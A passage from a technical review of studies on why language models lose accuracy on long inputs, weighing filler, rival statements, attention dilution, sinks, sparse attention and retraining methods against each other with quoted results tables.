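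Oddly, masking the filler lowered Llama's scores more than whitespace did in all four tasks. Both put the same distance between the evidence and the question, and masking also removes any harm the whitespace does, so it should have lowered scores less. Mistral's results were mixed. The individual figures are rough, since Du and colleagues ran each experiment once. In the addition task, for example, masking lowered Llama's score by 35 points at 7,500 tokens, 24 at 15,000, 70 at 26,250 and 50 at 30,000.

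Larger models lost much less. With 30,000 tokens of whitespace between evidence and question, GPT-4o lost 7.0 points on GSM8K, 3.1 on HumanEval, 1.0 on MMLU and nothing on the addition task. At that length, Gemini 2.0 gained 6.2 points on GSM8K and lost at most 3.9 on any other task.

The paper also proposes a remedy in which the model first recites the relevant evidence and then solves the problem in a new, short prompt that contains only the recited text. With 26,250 tokens of essays, this raised Mistral's accuracy on GSM8K from 35.5% to 66.7%. GPT-4o gained up to 4 points on one of RULER's question-answering tasks and up to 2.6 on another. All four explanations predict such a gain, because the short prompt removes both the filler and the distance. Some of the gain is unrelated to length, since Mistral also improved from 70.6% to 76.2% on problems without filler.

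### The same filler left visible

Liu (2026) objects in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* that masking creates an input that never occurs in training, with thousands of position numbers that have no text. Liu therefore compares masked filler with the same filler left visible.

The evidence is a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821", placed at a random depth. At the end, the model has to complete the same sentence. Liu measured the probability $p$ of the right number and compared it with the probability $p_{\text{short}}$ in a text containing only the evidence and the question:

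$$\text{loss} = \ln \frac{p_{\text{short}}}{p} .$$

The unit is the nat. A loss of 1 nat means that the probability has fallen to about 37% of its original value. These are the median losses for Qwen2.5-1.5B at 32,000 tokens:

| Text around the evidence | Loss in nats | Probability compared with the short text |
|---|---|---|
| Random numbers, visible | 0.004 | 99.6% |
| The same numbers, masked | 1.20 | 30% |
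| Competing statements about secret codes | 4.76 | 0.9% |

Filler made of random words or a repeated sentence was as harmless as filler made of numbers. Accuracy at this length was 96% to 99% across the three kinds of filler when the filler was visible, and 48% to 54% when it was masked.

At least for retrieval, this result seriously weakens the claim that length alone hurts. It also weakens the explanation that unfamiliar positions cause the harm, because the evidence was equally far from the question in both conditions and an unfamiliar distance should have done equal harm. The harm apparently came from the empty gap, so masking does not cleanly isolate the effect of position. Attention heads that normally attend to nearby text may behave abnormally when there is none, but nobody has tested this. The effect also varies between models, and the smaller Qwen2.5-0.5B lost only 0.1 to 0.4 nats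 under masking.

The result for visible filler also has limits. The question repeats the wording of the evidence, as in the easiest needle tests, so the evidence probably has a large margin, for which attention saturation predicts little loss. A question that matched the evidence only loosely would have been a harder test. One of the five models, OLMo-2-1B, did lose 0.57 nats with neutral filler at just 2,048 tokens.

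### Whitespace and essays

The objection about gaps does not apply to whitespace, which is visible to the model and occupies positions like any other text. Llama lost 19.4 points on MMLU even when the whitespace came before the evidence, so that nothing separated the evidence from the question.

However, whitespace can itself lower accuracy. Liu gave MMLU questions to Qwen2.5-1.5B at a length of 4,096 tokens. Accuracy was 59.1% without filler, 57.5% with visible neutral text, 53.9% with masked text and 36.0% with whitespace. At 2,048 tokens, whitespace had no such effect. One possible reason for the drop is that thousands of identical tokens have similar value vectors, which do not cancel out. Another is that long runs of blanks are rare in training text. Repetition alone probably does not explain the drop, because a repeated sentence did no harm in the retrieval task.

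The essay result is harder to dismiss because essays are ordinary visible text, and 30,000 tokens of them lowered Llama's MMLU score by 24.2 points. Liu repeated the masking experiment on MMLU and confirmed the loss, with Qwen2.5-7B scoring 11.3 to 17.7 points lower from 7,500 tokens onward. But he did not test visible neutral text on MMLU beyond 4,096 tokens, so, as he acknowledges, length may still matter in tasks that require more than copying a number.

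In such tasks, a model can also do worse without losing any information. *Reasoning Shift* found that added context makes models reason less before they answer. A few hundred tokens of distracting text shortened the reasoning of Qwen3.5-27B by 18% on average, and longer prompts shortened it by 50%. On competition mathematics, accuracy fell mainly on problems of medium and high difficulty. Shorter reasoning cannot explain the MMLU results, because the prompt there asked for an answer without reasoning.

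### Contradictions with no right answer

The largest loss in the retrieval experiment came from competing statements. Each had the same form as the evidence, with a key drawn at random from 51 nouns. Some therefore gave the river a different number, and, as in the decoy test with Gemma-3-4B, nothing indicated which number was correct. Texts of 2,048 tokens contained 3.2 such statements on average, and texts of 32,768 tokens contained 50.5.

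This ambiguity sets a minimum loss. With $k$ rivals, the evidence is equally likely to be any of $k+1$ statements. Even a model that retains all of them perfectly can do no better than give each number a probability of $1/(k+1)$, so its average loss is at least about $\ln(k+1)$. The table compares this minimum with the losses of Qwen2.5-1.5B at 2,048 tokens.

| Rival statements | Minimum loss from ambiguity | Measured loss |
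|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.03 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 1.37 |
| 2 | 1.10 | 2.24 |
| 3 | 1.39 | 2.48 |
| 4 | 1.61 | 2.71 |
| 5 | 1.79 | 3.26 |
| 6 or more | at least 1.95 | 3.45 |

Ambiguity accounts for about half of the loss. At 32,768 tokens, the minimum for 50 rivals is about 3.9 nats, and the measured median was 4.76. The rest may not be lost information either. With one rival, a model that had forgotten nothing but always gave 93% to the later statement and 7% to the earlier one would have an average loss of 1.37 nats, which is the measured value.

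Texts without a rival show the effect of similar wording more clearly. In such texts of up to 2,048 tokens, the five models lost only 0.02 to 0.34 nats and their accuracy was between 97% and 100%, so statements about the secret codes of other things did little harm. Whether they would do more harm in longer texts is unknown, because every text of 4,096 tokens or more contained at least one rival. The comparison at 32,000 tokens therefore mostly measures how models respond to contradictions.

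### Attention on the evidence and the size of the loss

Liu also recorded attention in 126,473 trials of 512 to 2,048 tokens. For each model, he chose the eight heads that attended most to the evidence in the short text. He measured these heads' average attention weight $a^*$ from the last position to the evidence, and fitted the loss to $\ln(1/a^*)$. If the probability of the right answer were proportional to the attention weight, the slope would be 1.

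| Model | Variance explained by attention | Variance explained by log length | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 35% | 3% | 1.40 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 58% | 5% | 2.22 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 41% | 7% | 1.68 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 35% | 2% | 3.97 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 45% | 8% | 2.75 |

A slope of 2.22 means that halving the attention weight cuts the probability of the right answer to about a fifth, but the real relation is curved. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the loss stayed near zero until the weight had fallen to about 0.35, roughly half its value in the short text, and then rose steeply. In the two models tested over the whole range from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens, attention explained about a third of the variance there, and log length explained 2% to 3%.

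The rivals also complicate this result, because when two statements match the question equally well, a model should divide both its attention and its answer between them. A lower weight on the evidence then reflects the ambiguity and does not cause forgetting. In texts without rivals, attention explained only 2% to 10% of the variance, partly because the losses there were small and left little to explain. Most of the correlation therefore comes from the difference between contradictory and consistent texts. The effect of length also looked weak partly because the longest texts in the main analysis were only four times as long as the shortest.

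### Questions with one right answer

In *The First Drop of Ink*, Gao, Chen and Huang (2026) avoided the ambiguity by hiding a passage that contained the answer to a question among three kinds of other passages. Hard passages were on the same topic as the question, and the researchers used GPT-4o mini to remove any that contained the answer. Random passages came from Wikipedia, and easy passages repeated a few words about green grass and blue sky. Questions in three of the four sets require a single fact, while those in the fourth, HotpotQA, require the model to combine facts.

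The paper's detailed results allow a comparison that the paper does not make. A 128,000-token text with 3% hard passages contains about as many of them as a 4,000-token text made up entirely of hard passages. The table gives the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B, with each figure based on 200 questions.

| Input | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | PopQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 tokens, easy filler | 89.0% | 97.0% | 96.0% | 86.5% |
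| 128,000 tokens, easy filler | 87.0% | 96.0% | 92.0% | 70.0% |
| 4,000 tokens, all hard | 82.5% | 90.0% | 89.0% | 67.0% |
| 128,000 tokens, 3% hard, rest easy | 78.0% | 90.5% | 86.0% | 57.5% |
| 128,000 tokens, all hard | 62.0% | 77.5% | 75.0% | 48.0% |

For single facts, adding 124,000 tokens of easy filler lowered scores by 1 to 4 points. With the same number of hard passages (ones that look relevant), the extra filler lowered scores by at most 4.5 points. Filling the whole text with hard passages lowered them by another 11 to 16 points. The number of hard passages therefore mattered much more than the number of tokens.

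On HotpotQA, however, easy filler alone lowered scores by 16.5 points, mostly beyond 64,000 tokens. This fits the idea that length does more harm when a model has to combine facts. Model size also matters. With easy filler, Qwen3-Next-80B lost no points on HotpotQA, whereas Llama-3.2-1B lost 13.5 points on HotpotQA and 20.5 on Natural Questions.

The choice of "neutral" text can also change the conclusion. At 128,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B scored 70.0% on HotpotQA when the filler was one repeated phrase and 49.0% when it was random Wikipedia passages. Few real inputs consist of a repeated phrase, so random passages are probably more realistic filler.

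The first hard passages lowered accuracy the most. At 128,000 tokens, accuracy on Natural Questions was 87.0% with only easy filler, 72.5% with 10% hard passages and 62.0% with 100%. Gao and colleagues explain this curve with the softmax formula. In the heads that find the evidence, a hard token's attention score was on average 5.83 higher than an easy token's, so it received about 340 times as much weight. At a share of 10%, hard passages would receive about 97% of the weight that goes to distractors, so adding more would change little.

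The formula matches the shape of the drop but makes it too sudden. It predicts that a share of 1% would remove roughly three quarters of the evidence's weight, yet accuracy fell by only 1.5 points. Models can evidently lose much of their attention on the evidence before they start to fail, as in the secret-code task.

Gao and colleagues also removed passages from long inputs, and they conclude that filtering helps mainly because it shortens the text. Their best evidence comes from inputs of 131,000 tokens in which 20% of the passages were hard. They removed only random passages, so the amount of hard text stayed at about 26,000 tokens. As they shortened these inputs to 47,000 tokens, accuracy rose about as much as when they removed hard passages from inputs that had started with 80% hard passages. Random passages must therefore do some harm, although this could come from their content as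 well as their number. A further test removed both types in proportion. It does not isolate length, as the paper says it does, because it also removed about four fifths of the hard passages.

### Smaller tests with matched lengths

Repantis, Gawde and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Semantic Competition from Context Length in RAG Reading*, gave two small models a passage containing the answer and 19 others of the same length. In one condition, all 19 ranked highly in a keyword search for the question. In the other, 15 of them came from much further down the ranking. The share of exactly correct answers was as follows:

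| Model | Answer passage only | 19 strong competitors | 4 strong, 15 weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 52.5% | 24.5% | 30.5% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 51.5% | 22.0% | 26.5% |

Weaker competitors helped, although Qwen's gain could be due to chance (95% confidence interval: −0.5 to 9.5 points). But Phi-2 recovered only about a fifth of its loss, and Qwen about a seventh. Four strong competitors remained, and even the weak ones were real passages from the same collection, so the remaining loss does not measure the effect of length alone. Qwen's gain in exact answers disappeared when the passages were 80 words long instead of 50. In that version, strong competitors had lowered its score by only 1.5 points, so there was little to recover.

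Adapala (2025), in *Cognitive Load Limits in Large Language Models*, compared the effects of neutral and irrelevant text on multi-step questions. Gemini 2.0 Flash answered 85% correctly without filler, 82% with neutral filler and 72% when irrelevant material of the same length made up 80% of the input. Only the drop to 72% was clearly more than chance. However, the irrelevant segments alternated with the evidence, so they also broke it up. Accuracy was 78% when they all came before the evidence. Only Gemini's results are usable among the five models, because three scored 0% even without filler and many of GPT-4o's answers were cut off.

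### When new values replace old ones

In psychology, proactive interference means that something learned earlier makes it harder to remember something newer. Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, tested language models for it with a stream of updates to 46 categories. "Visual art", for example, might change from one style to another hundreds of times, and the model had to give the latest value. This question has a definite answer, unlike the one in the secret-code task.

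Accuracy fell roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of updates, often to nearly zero. Wrong answers were mostly earlier values of the same category, and telling the models to ignore earlier values helped only slightly. Accuracy declined gradually when updates to different categories alternated, but when all the updates to one category came together, it stayed nearly perfect up to a certain number of updates and then collapsed.

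Adding updates also lengthens the input, so Wang and Sun ran a version that kept the length fixed and varied how many of the 46 categories the model had to report. Llama 4 Maverick was almost always right when it had to report two categories, but its accuracy was below 5% when it had to report all 46. The input's length therefore did not stop the model from finding the latest values. But the amount of competing text was also constant, so this experiment measures the difficulty of reporting many answers rather than the effect of interference itself.

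In *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, Chattaraj and Raj (2026) gave 39 models identical streams of values and asked for either the first value in each category or the latest. With three values per category, average accuracy was about 94% for both questions. With 300, it was 25% for the first value and 3% for the latest. The text was the same for both questions, so neither its length nor its content can explain the difference between them.

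Rival statements still hurt performance when the question is definite, so ambiguity is not the only cause. But a question about the latest value also requires the model to use the order of the values, because all 300 match the category equally well. A model could fail because the earlier values outweigh the latest one in attention, or because it cannot identify which came last. The errors fit either explanation. Among wrong answers to this question, 56% were earlier values of the same category and 43% contained no value.

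The two studies disagree on some details. Wang and Sun found that models invented values more often as the number of updates grew, whereas invented values made up less than 1% of the errors that Chattaraj and Raj classified. Wang and Sun also found that larger models resisted interference better, while Chattaraj and Raj found no clear relation between size and accuracy on latest values. Individual models differed widely on a combined score with a maximum of about 188. For latest values, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 170, GPT-5 scored 99 and Llama-3.2-1B scored 1.

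## Experiments that measure or change attention

In the secret-code experiments, models did worse when they gave the evidence less attention weight, but the contradictory statements could have caused both the lower weight and the worse performance. To test whether attention is the cause, researchers have to change it directly. Changing it in a trained model leaves the rest of the model the same. Training a new model with a different kind of attention gives weaker evidence, because the new model may also learn other things differently.

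### Ten thousand documents in one input

Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues used all of these methods in *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (July 2026). They fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, to read a collection of documents and a question, then reply with the four-digit code of the document that answers it. They trained the model, called BlockSearch, on collections of 256 documents and tested it on collections of up to 10,000 documents (about 950,000 tokens) from MS MARCO, a set of web-search questions.

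This setup rules out limited storage and unfamiliar distances between tokens as explanations for any loss. The KV cache keeps every document in full. The model reads each document separately, starting from position zero, and the question is always at position 300, so adding documents does not lengthen those distances.

The table shows how often three systems named the right document and how much attention BlockSearch gave it. The attention weight is the median over six heads that carry the retrieval signal in one layer, and the last column is the right document's share of that layer's output.

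| Documents | BlockSearch | Embedding retriever | Gemini 3 Flash | Weight on right document | Share of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 95.8% | 95.5% | 95.0% | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| 1,000 | 75.2% | 75.2% | 72.8% | 0.48 | 0.74 |
| 2,500 | 43.8% | 52.8% | 52.0% | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| 5,000 | 18.8% | 38.5% | 35.0% | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| 10,000 | 0.2% | 20.2% | 16.2% | 0.002 | 0.01 |

### How much is harder competition

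The embedding retriever starts from the same base model as BlockSearch and trains on the same data. It turns the question and each document into vectors and picks the document whose vector is closest to the question's. It scores each document independently, so no softmax spreads a fixed amount of weight over the collection. The retriever still fell from 95.5% to 20.2% as the collection grew, because more documents outscored the right one.

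The way Gollapudi and colleagues built the collections makes this worse. For each of the 400 test questions, they chose 24 distractors (documents similar to the question). The smaller collections contained all 400 correct documents and a random selection of the distractors. A collection of 500 documents therefore had an average of about 0.25 distractors per question, while the collection of 10,000 had 24. The number of distractors per question grew almost a hundredfold as the collection grew 20-fold. Some distractors may also have answered the question, in which case part of the decline would come from ambiguity about which document was correct.

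With 1,000 documents, BlockSearch was exactly as accurate as the embedding retriever, even though the attention weight on the right document had fallen from 0.82 to 0.48. With 2,500 documents, the weight was 0.10 and BlockSearch was only 9 points behind. It fell far behind only in the larger collections. On MS MARCO, harder competition alone lowered the embedding retriever's accuracy by 75 points, while BlockSearch lost 96.

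With 10,000 documents from HotpotQA, the embedding retriever still found a correct document for 79.5% of questions, while BlockSearch found one for 0.5%. Most of BlockSearch's loss there must come from how it uses attention.

Gemini 3 Flash, which had no special training for the task, dropped from 95.0% to 16.2%. Gollapudi and colleagues cite this drop as evidence that the collapse is not specific to their model. However, Gemini stayed within about 4 points of the embedding retriever at every size. A system with no dilution would have declined almost as much, so the drop is not evidence of dilution in Gemini.

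### Noise that does not average out

The researchers measured the output of the layer in which BlockSearch chooses the first digit of its answer, and split it into the part that came from the right document and the part that came from everything else. With 500 documents, the two parts had lengths of 43.0 and 17.5. With 10,000 documents, the lengths were 0.2 and 29.9. The length of the whole output fell by only 36%, so the layer still wrote strongly into the residual stream, but almost all of what it wrote came from the wrong documents.

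The combined length of the wrong documents' values fell by 11%, from 33.6 to 29.9, as the number of documents grew from 2,500 to 10,000. If the values had been unrelated and the weight spread evenly over them, they would have cancelled each other more as their number grew, and the length would have roughly halved.

One way to avoid cancellation is to concentrate the weight on a few strong rivals. But different questions have different rivals, so the outputs for different questions should then remain different. Instead, they became more alike. The median cosine similarity between them rose from 0.47 to 0.90. This points to values with a shared direction. Little of it came from the token that opens every document and acts as an attention sink. At 10,000 documents, the content of wrong documents had a length equal to 87% of the whole output's, compared with 35% for the opening token. (The parts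 point in different directions, so their lengths add up to more than 100%.)

Subtracting the shared direction in later layers would not have been enough here. A similarity of 0.90 implies that about a tenth of the output's squared length is specific to the question. For an output of length 30.3, the question-specific part has a length of about 9.6, which is still about 45 times the right document's 0.2.

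A second BlockSearch, based on the 360-million-parameter model SmolLM2, showed the same pattern. The right document's share of the output fell from 0.64 to nearly zero, while the output's length fell by 43%. These measurements alone do not prove that the lost share caused the wrong answers.

### A query that gets worse

The larger number of documents explains less than half of the fall in attention. Twenty times as many similar competitors would divide the odds of attending to the right document by 20, a loss of $\ln 20 = 3.0$ nats, and lower its softmax weight from 0.82 to about 0.2. Gollapudi and colleagues measured a loss of 7.9 nats, which lowered the weight to 0.002. The other 4.9 nats came from the right document's score falling relative to the rest. Its highest score dropped from 25.3 to 13.9.

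A change in the query must have caused that drop, not the right document's keys. BlockSearch reads every document separately, so the keys do not depend on which other documents are in the collection. Documents do get new codes in each collection, but controlling for this changed the score by at most 0.17. The query vector, however, comes from earlier layers, which had already attended to the whole collection. Weak or noisy retrieval in those layers apparently produces a worse query in the next one, which then retrieves even less.

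A fixed margin explained nearly all of the decline in Forde's model, but in BlockSearch the margin shrank, so noise and saturation made each other worse. The usual account of attention saturation doesn't include this kind of feedback.

Some heads still gave the right document the highest score when the model failed to name it. With 5,000 documents, at least one of the layer's 16 heads scored the right document highest for 33% of questions, although the model answered only 18.8% correctly. With 10,000 documents, the share of questions with at least one such head fell to 8%. This measure is generous, because the model has no way to select the head that is right.

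### Scaling, sinks and routing

Gollapudi and colleagues then tried to fix the problem in three ways. The table shows how often each version found a correct document in the largest collections, which had 10,000 documents for MS MARCO and HotpotQA and about 8,600 for Natural Questions.

| Version | MS MARCO | HotpotQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlockSearch | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| Learned sink | 2.5% | 1.0% | 1.5% |
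| Log-length scaling | 16.5% | 56.8% | 30.3% |
| Routing | 18.8% | 78.5% | 34.6% |
| Scaling and routing | 20.5% | 72.5% | 34.3% |
| Embedding retriever | 20.2% | 79.5% | 39.6% |

The researchers trained the model with the learned sink, a constant in the softmax denominator, but switched it off for the tests. Leaving it on raised the MS MARCO result only from 2.5% to 2.8%. A small effect was expected, because the sink reduces attention to right and wrong documents by the same factor.

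Log-length scaling, the standard remedy for saturation, helped much more, but this version was also trained separately, so it may have learned other differences. In the largest MS MARCO collection, the right document still received only 0.02 of the attention weight, about as much as in the unmodified BlockSearch with 5,000 documents. Yet the scaled model came within 4 points of the embedding retriever, whereas the unmodified one had trailed it by 20, so similar attention weights can accompany quite different results.

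Routing is the best causal test because it uses the original BlockSearch with the same weights, text and positions. After 16 layers, the model ranks all documents by their attention scores, and later layers attend only to the top 256. This raises accuracy on HotpotQA from 0.5% to 78.5%.

Routing keeps the strongest competitors, the 256 documents the model itself ranks highest, so the harm must come largely from the thousands of weaker ones it removes. For 96% of MS MARCO questions, the right document was among the 256, although it was almost never ranked first. The early layers had not lost it, but the later layers could not pick it out from the full collection. Routing reduces dilution and noise together, and also returns the model to the number of documents it had in training, so the experiment cannot separate these effects.

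In LIMIT, a harder test, the task is to find someone who likes a certain thing, such as Joshua trees, among up to 10,000 people. With 10,000 people, the embedding retriever named a correct person in 2.9% of cases, scaling alone in 1.3%, and scaling with routing in 13.5%. Accuracy for scaling with routing was 50.1% with 46 people, so the method slowed the decline but did not stop it.

These models are very small, and they were tested on collections 40 times as large as any in their training. Their collapse shows that dilution can make a model fail, but larger models trained for longer may have much larger margins.

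### Generating with only the top-scoring tokens

Joshi and colleagues made a similar change to 20 ordinary language models, also without retraining. While a model generated its answer, each attention head used only the tokens with the highest scores. At the stricter of the two main settings, a head kept one token in 50, or about 640 of 32,000. The researchers computed every score before selecting, so a poor guess about which tokens matter could not affect the results.

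With this change, the large models scored about the same on six of the harder RULER tasks as they did with full attention. Qwen2.5-72B stayed within 3 points of its full-attention score, and the Qwen3.5 and Gemma 3 models, which use full attention in only some of their layers, hardly changed at any size. If dilution were a serious problem, the change should have helped a lot, because a head whose evidence has a margin of 8 gives it 0.09 of the weight among 32,000 tokens and 0.82 among 640.

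The scores would have risen if the combined noise from low-scoring tokens had caused many errors during generation. In these models, the evidence either already had a large enough margin or remained readable despite the noise. Training probably explains the difference from BlockSearch, since 32,000 tokens is a normal length for these models.

However, the heads excluded low-scoring tokens only during generation. The models had processed the prompt with full attention, so any noise from that stage was already in the stored keys and values. By then, the representations of the question's tokens may also have contained information from the evidence, so the sparse heads had less to retrieve. Distractors have high scores and are usually kept, so the experiment does not show how much harm they do.

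Small models with standard attention were less robust. Qwen2.5-1.5B fell from 60 to 38 at the stricter setting, but recovered nearly all of the loss with vAttention, which selects some of the tokens at random. A random sample can approximate the average of the tokens left out, so the small model seems to depend on that average. Its later layers may have learned to expect what looks like noise in the attention weights.

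Joshi and colleagues compared inputs of 32,000 and 128,000 tokens on LOFT, a set of retrieval and question-answering tasks, and did not find that the longer inputs tolerated more sparsity. They might have been expected to, since the evidence stays the same size while the filler grows. The number of tokens that heads need therefore seems to grow with the input, which would fit some dispersion of attention. The comparison is rough, though, because it covers only two levels of sparsity.

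Qwen3.5-27B also lost little accuracy on competition mathematics, even though it wrote about 25,000 tokens per problem and small errors could have built up at every step.

As a coding agent, the same model fixed 61.4% of software bugs with full attention and 51.8% at the stricter setting. Many of the sparse-attention runs failed because the server crashed. On the 58 tasks where every version produced a testable patch, the rates were 77.6% and 75.9%. But that comparison excludes tasks where the agent ran out of turns, which happened 4 times with full attention and 11 times at the stricter setting.

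The researchers also estimated that, without crashes, full attention would score 66.7% and the stricter setting 59.1%. They also attribute this remaining gap to the server, which does not follow, because the estimate already corrects for the crashes. Extreme sparsity probably reduces performance somewhat in long agent sessions.

### Gates, sinks and stretched positions

In *Gated Sparse Attention*, Shen and Shen (2026) train models with sparse attention, in which a small scoring network selects about 2,000 tokens for the attention heads to use for each query. They also add output gates, which reduce attention sinks. At 128,000 tokens, the RULER scores are 31.7 for standard attention, 36.8 with sparsity alone, 58.8 with gates alone and 62.2 with both.

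Attending to about 2,000 tokens instead of 128,000 lowers the margin the evidence needs by about 4.1. If dilution had caused most of the standard model's loss, sparsity should have recovered more than 5 points. Dilution could still be the main cause if the scoring network, which was also trained on short texts, often failed to select the evidence.

The large gain from gates appears to support the idea that attention sinks waste capacity. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, provide a comparison that points elsewhere. They trained models with and without gates on texts of up to 32,000 tokens, then stretched the positions with YaRN to reach 128,000. They also tested the stretched models at the old length:

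| Model | 32,000 tokens, original positions | 32,000 tokens, stretched positions | 128,000 tokens, stretched positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 79.5 | 37.9 | 31.7 |
| With gates | 79.8 | 72.9 | 58.8 |

With the original positions, the gates made almost no difference, so sinks did little harm within the trained length. Stretching the positions then lowered the standard model's score by 41.6 points on inputs no longer than before. Quadrupling the input length lowered it by only another 6.3 points. Most of the gates' advantage at 128,000 tokens therefore comes from making the model less sensitive to a change in position encoding.

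Qiu and colleagues suggest that standard models rely on their sinks to regulate attention, and that the sinks adapt poorly when positions change. This fits with what Wertheimer and colleagues found, that unfamiliar rotation angles draw attention away from the sink. The two versions are separately trained models, so comparing them gives weaker evidence than comparing original and stretched positions, which involves no retraining.

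Shen and Shen's scores for standard and gated attention may not be independent measurements. They match those of Qiu and colleagues to the first decimal at all six lengths, although the two papers describe different training runs. If the scores are not independent, the 5-point gain from sparsity comes from comparing models with different training and is weak evidence about the effect of sparsity.

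### Spreading attention without adding text

Attention can also spread out when the length of the text stays the same. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Attention Entropy is a Key Factor*, split a context into pieces that Llama-3.1-8B read separately. Only the question at the end could attend to all of them. They measured the spread of attention by its entropy,

$$H = -\sum_i \alpha_i \ln \alpha_i ,$$

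which is 3.0 for even attention over 20 tokens and 5.0 for even attention over about 150.

On simple recall tasks with 4,000 tokens, the model scored 99.9% when it read the text whole, 79.2% when it read the text as four separate pieces, 25.9% with eight pieces and 0.3% with 32. The entropy of the attention weights also rose, even though the number of tokens stayed the same. The keys of separately read pieces were shorter vectors, which made the attention scores smaller and the weights flatter.

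In a related test on predicting text, entropy had a correlation of about 0.95 with the logarithm of the model's perplexity, a measure of prediction error. Zhang and colleagues point out that this correlation does not establish a cause, so they also changed the attention in the trained model. One change put the same short instruction before every piece, so that all the pieces shared one sink. The other made each head attend only to the two pieces with the highest scores. Both changes lowered the entropy and recovered some of the lost accuracy.

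But both changes affect more than entropy. A shared opening makes the model's vectors more like those it produced in training, and selecting pieces removes competing text. High entropy may be a symptom of unfamiliar input rather than the cause of the errors. BlockSearch supports this interpretation, because it also processes documents separately and was right 95.8% of the time with 500 of them. Separate processing seems to cause problems mainly for models that weren't trained on it.

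### Pushing attention toward chosen tokens

The most direct way to change attention is to add a constant to the attention scores of certain tokens. Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, did this for articles, prepositions and punctuation because they suspected that these tokens pass context along a sentence. At the strongest setting, the tokens received 16% to 24% more attention.

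The extra attention did not significantly help GPT-2 or Llama-3.2-1B. In OPT-1.3B, it helped slightly over distances of 10 to 30 tokens and hurt slightly beyond 40. Llama-3.2-3B got worse, but that result comes from only two runs. Dangal and Shakya conclude that average attention mostly describes a model's behavior rather than controlling it.

That conclusion is too broad because the researchers moved attention toward grammatical words rather than evidence, and more attention to commas would not obviously help a model find a fact. Attention also rose by only about a fifth, which is surprisingly little. Adding 2 to a score multiplies its exponential by 7.4, so such a small rise would be expected only if these tokens already held most of the weight. The researchers confirmed the rise only for tokens five positions back, although they tested the effects at distances of up to 95.

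Average attention fell by 90% in Llama-3.2-1B and by 82% in OPT-1.3B as distance increased from 5 to 80 tokens. But in a retrieval test with one target name and three competing names, moving the target from 10 to 80 tokens back raised Llama's accuracy from 35.5% to 58.5% and OPT's from 36.0% to 84.0%. Moving the target also changed the spacing between the competing facts, which may have made them easier to tell apart.

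Average attention over all heads was a poor guide to retrieval. The relation was much closer in Liu's regression, which used only the eight heads that attended most to the evidence. Retrieval depends on a few heads, and averaging them with hundreds of others can hide what they do.

### Retraining a model to focus

Pei, Zhen and colleagues (2026) argue in *FOCUSFT* that dilution harms learning during training. If a model hardly attends to the relevant text while it trains, it learns little about using that text. In each training step, their method, FocuSFT, first adapts a temporary set of weights to the current example in two small steps. It then trains the main weights with the temporary ones in place, and discards the temporary ones afterward. During training, context tokens can also attend to later context tokens, which is meant to remove the first token's special role as a sink.

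The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on 3,000 examples of up to 4,096 tokens. They then tested it on BABILong, which hides the facts for simple reasoning questions in long stories, and repeated the training with each part of the method on its own:

| Training | 4,000 tokens | 8,000 tokens | 16,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 70.2% | 62.6% | 47.4% | 33.2% |
| Two-way attention only | 65.4% | 57.6% | 46.0% | 33.0% |
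| Temporary weights only | 82.4% | 72.6% | 56.6% | 39.0% |
| Both (FocuSFT) | 84.4% | 72.8% | 57.6% | 42.8% |

In one example of 4,096 tokens, FocuSFT cut the attention on the first five tokens (the attention sink) from 30.1% to 0.06% and raised the attention on the context from 13.5% to 41.4%. Pei and colleagues credit two-way attention with removing the sink, but two-way attention alone made the model less accurate. The temporary weights produced most of the gain, even with ordinary one-way attention, so less attention on the sink does not by itself mean better answers. The attention figures also come from the training setup, whereas the model answered the test questions with one-way attention.

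FocuSFT made the model better at the task but did little to slow its decline as inputs grew longer. Its advantage over standard training shrank from 14.2 points at 4,000 tokens to 9.6 at 32,000. The advantage should have grown with length if the method worked mainly by relieving dilution. At 32,000 tokens, the model trained with FocuSFT kept 51% of its short-text accuracy, compared with 47% for the standard model.

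The gains also depended on how many facts a question required. At 16,000 tokens, accuracy on questions about a single fact fell from 57% to 52%, while accuracy on questions about the order of events rose from 37% to 67%. On RULER, the score for finding the most common words in a 16,000-token text rose from 72.9% to 81.1%, while the score for following a chain of references stayed at about 94%.
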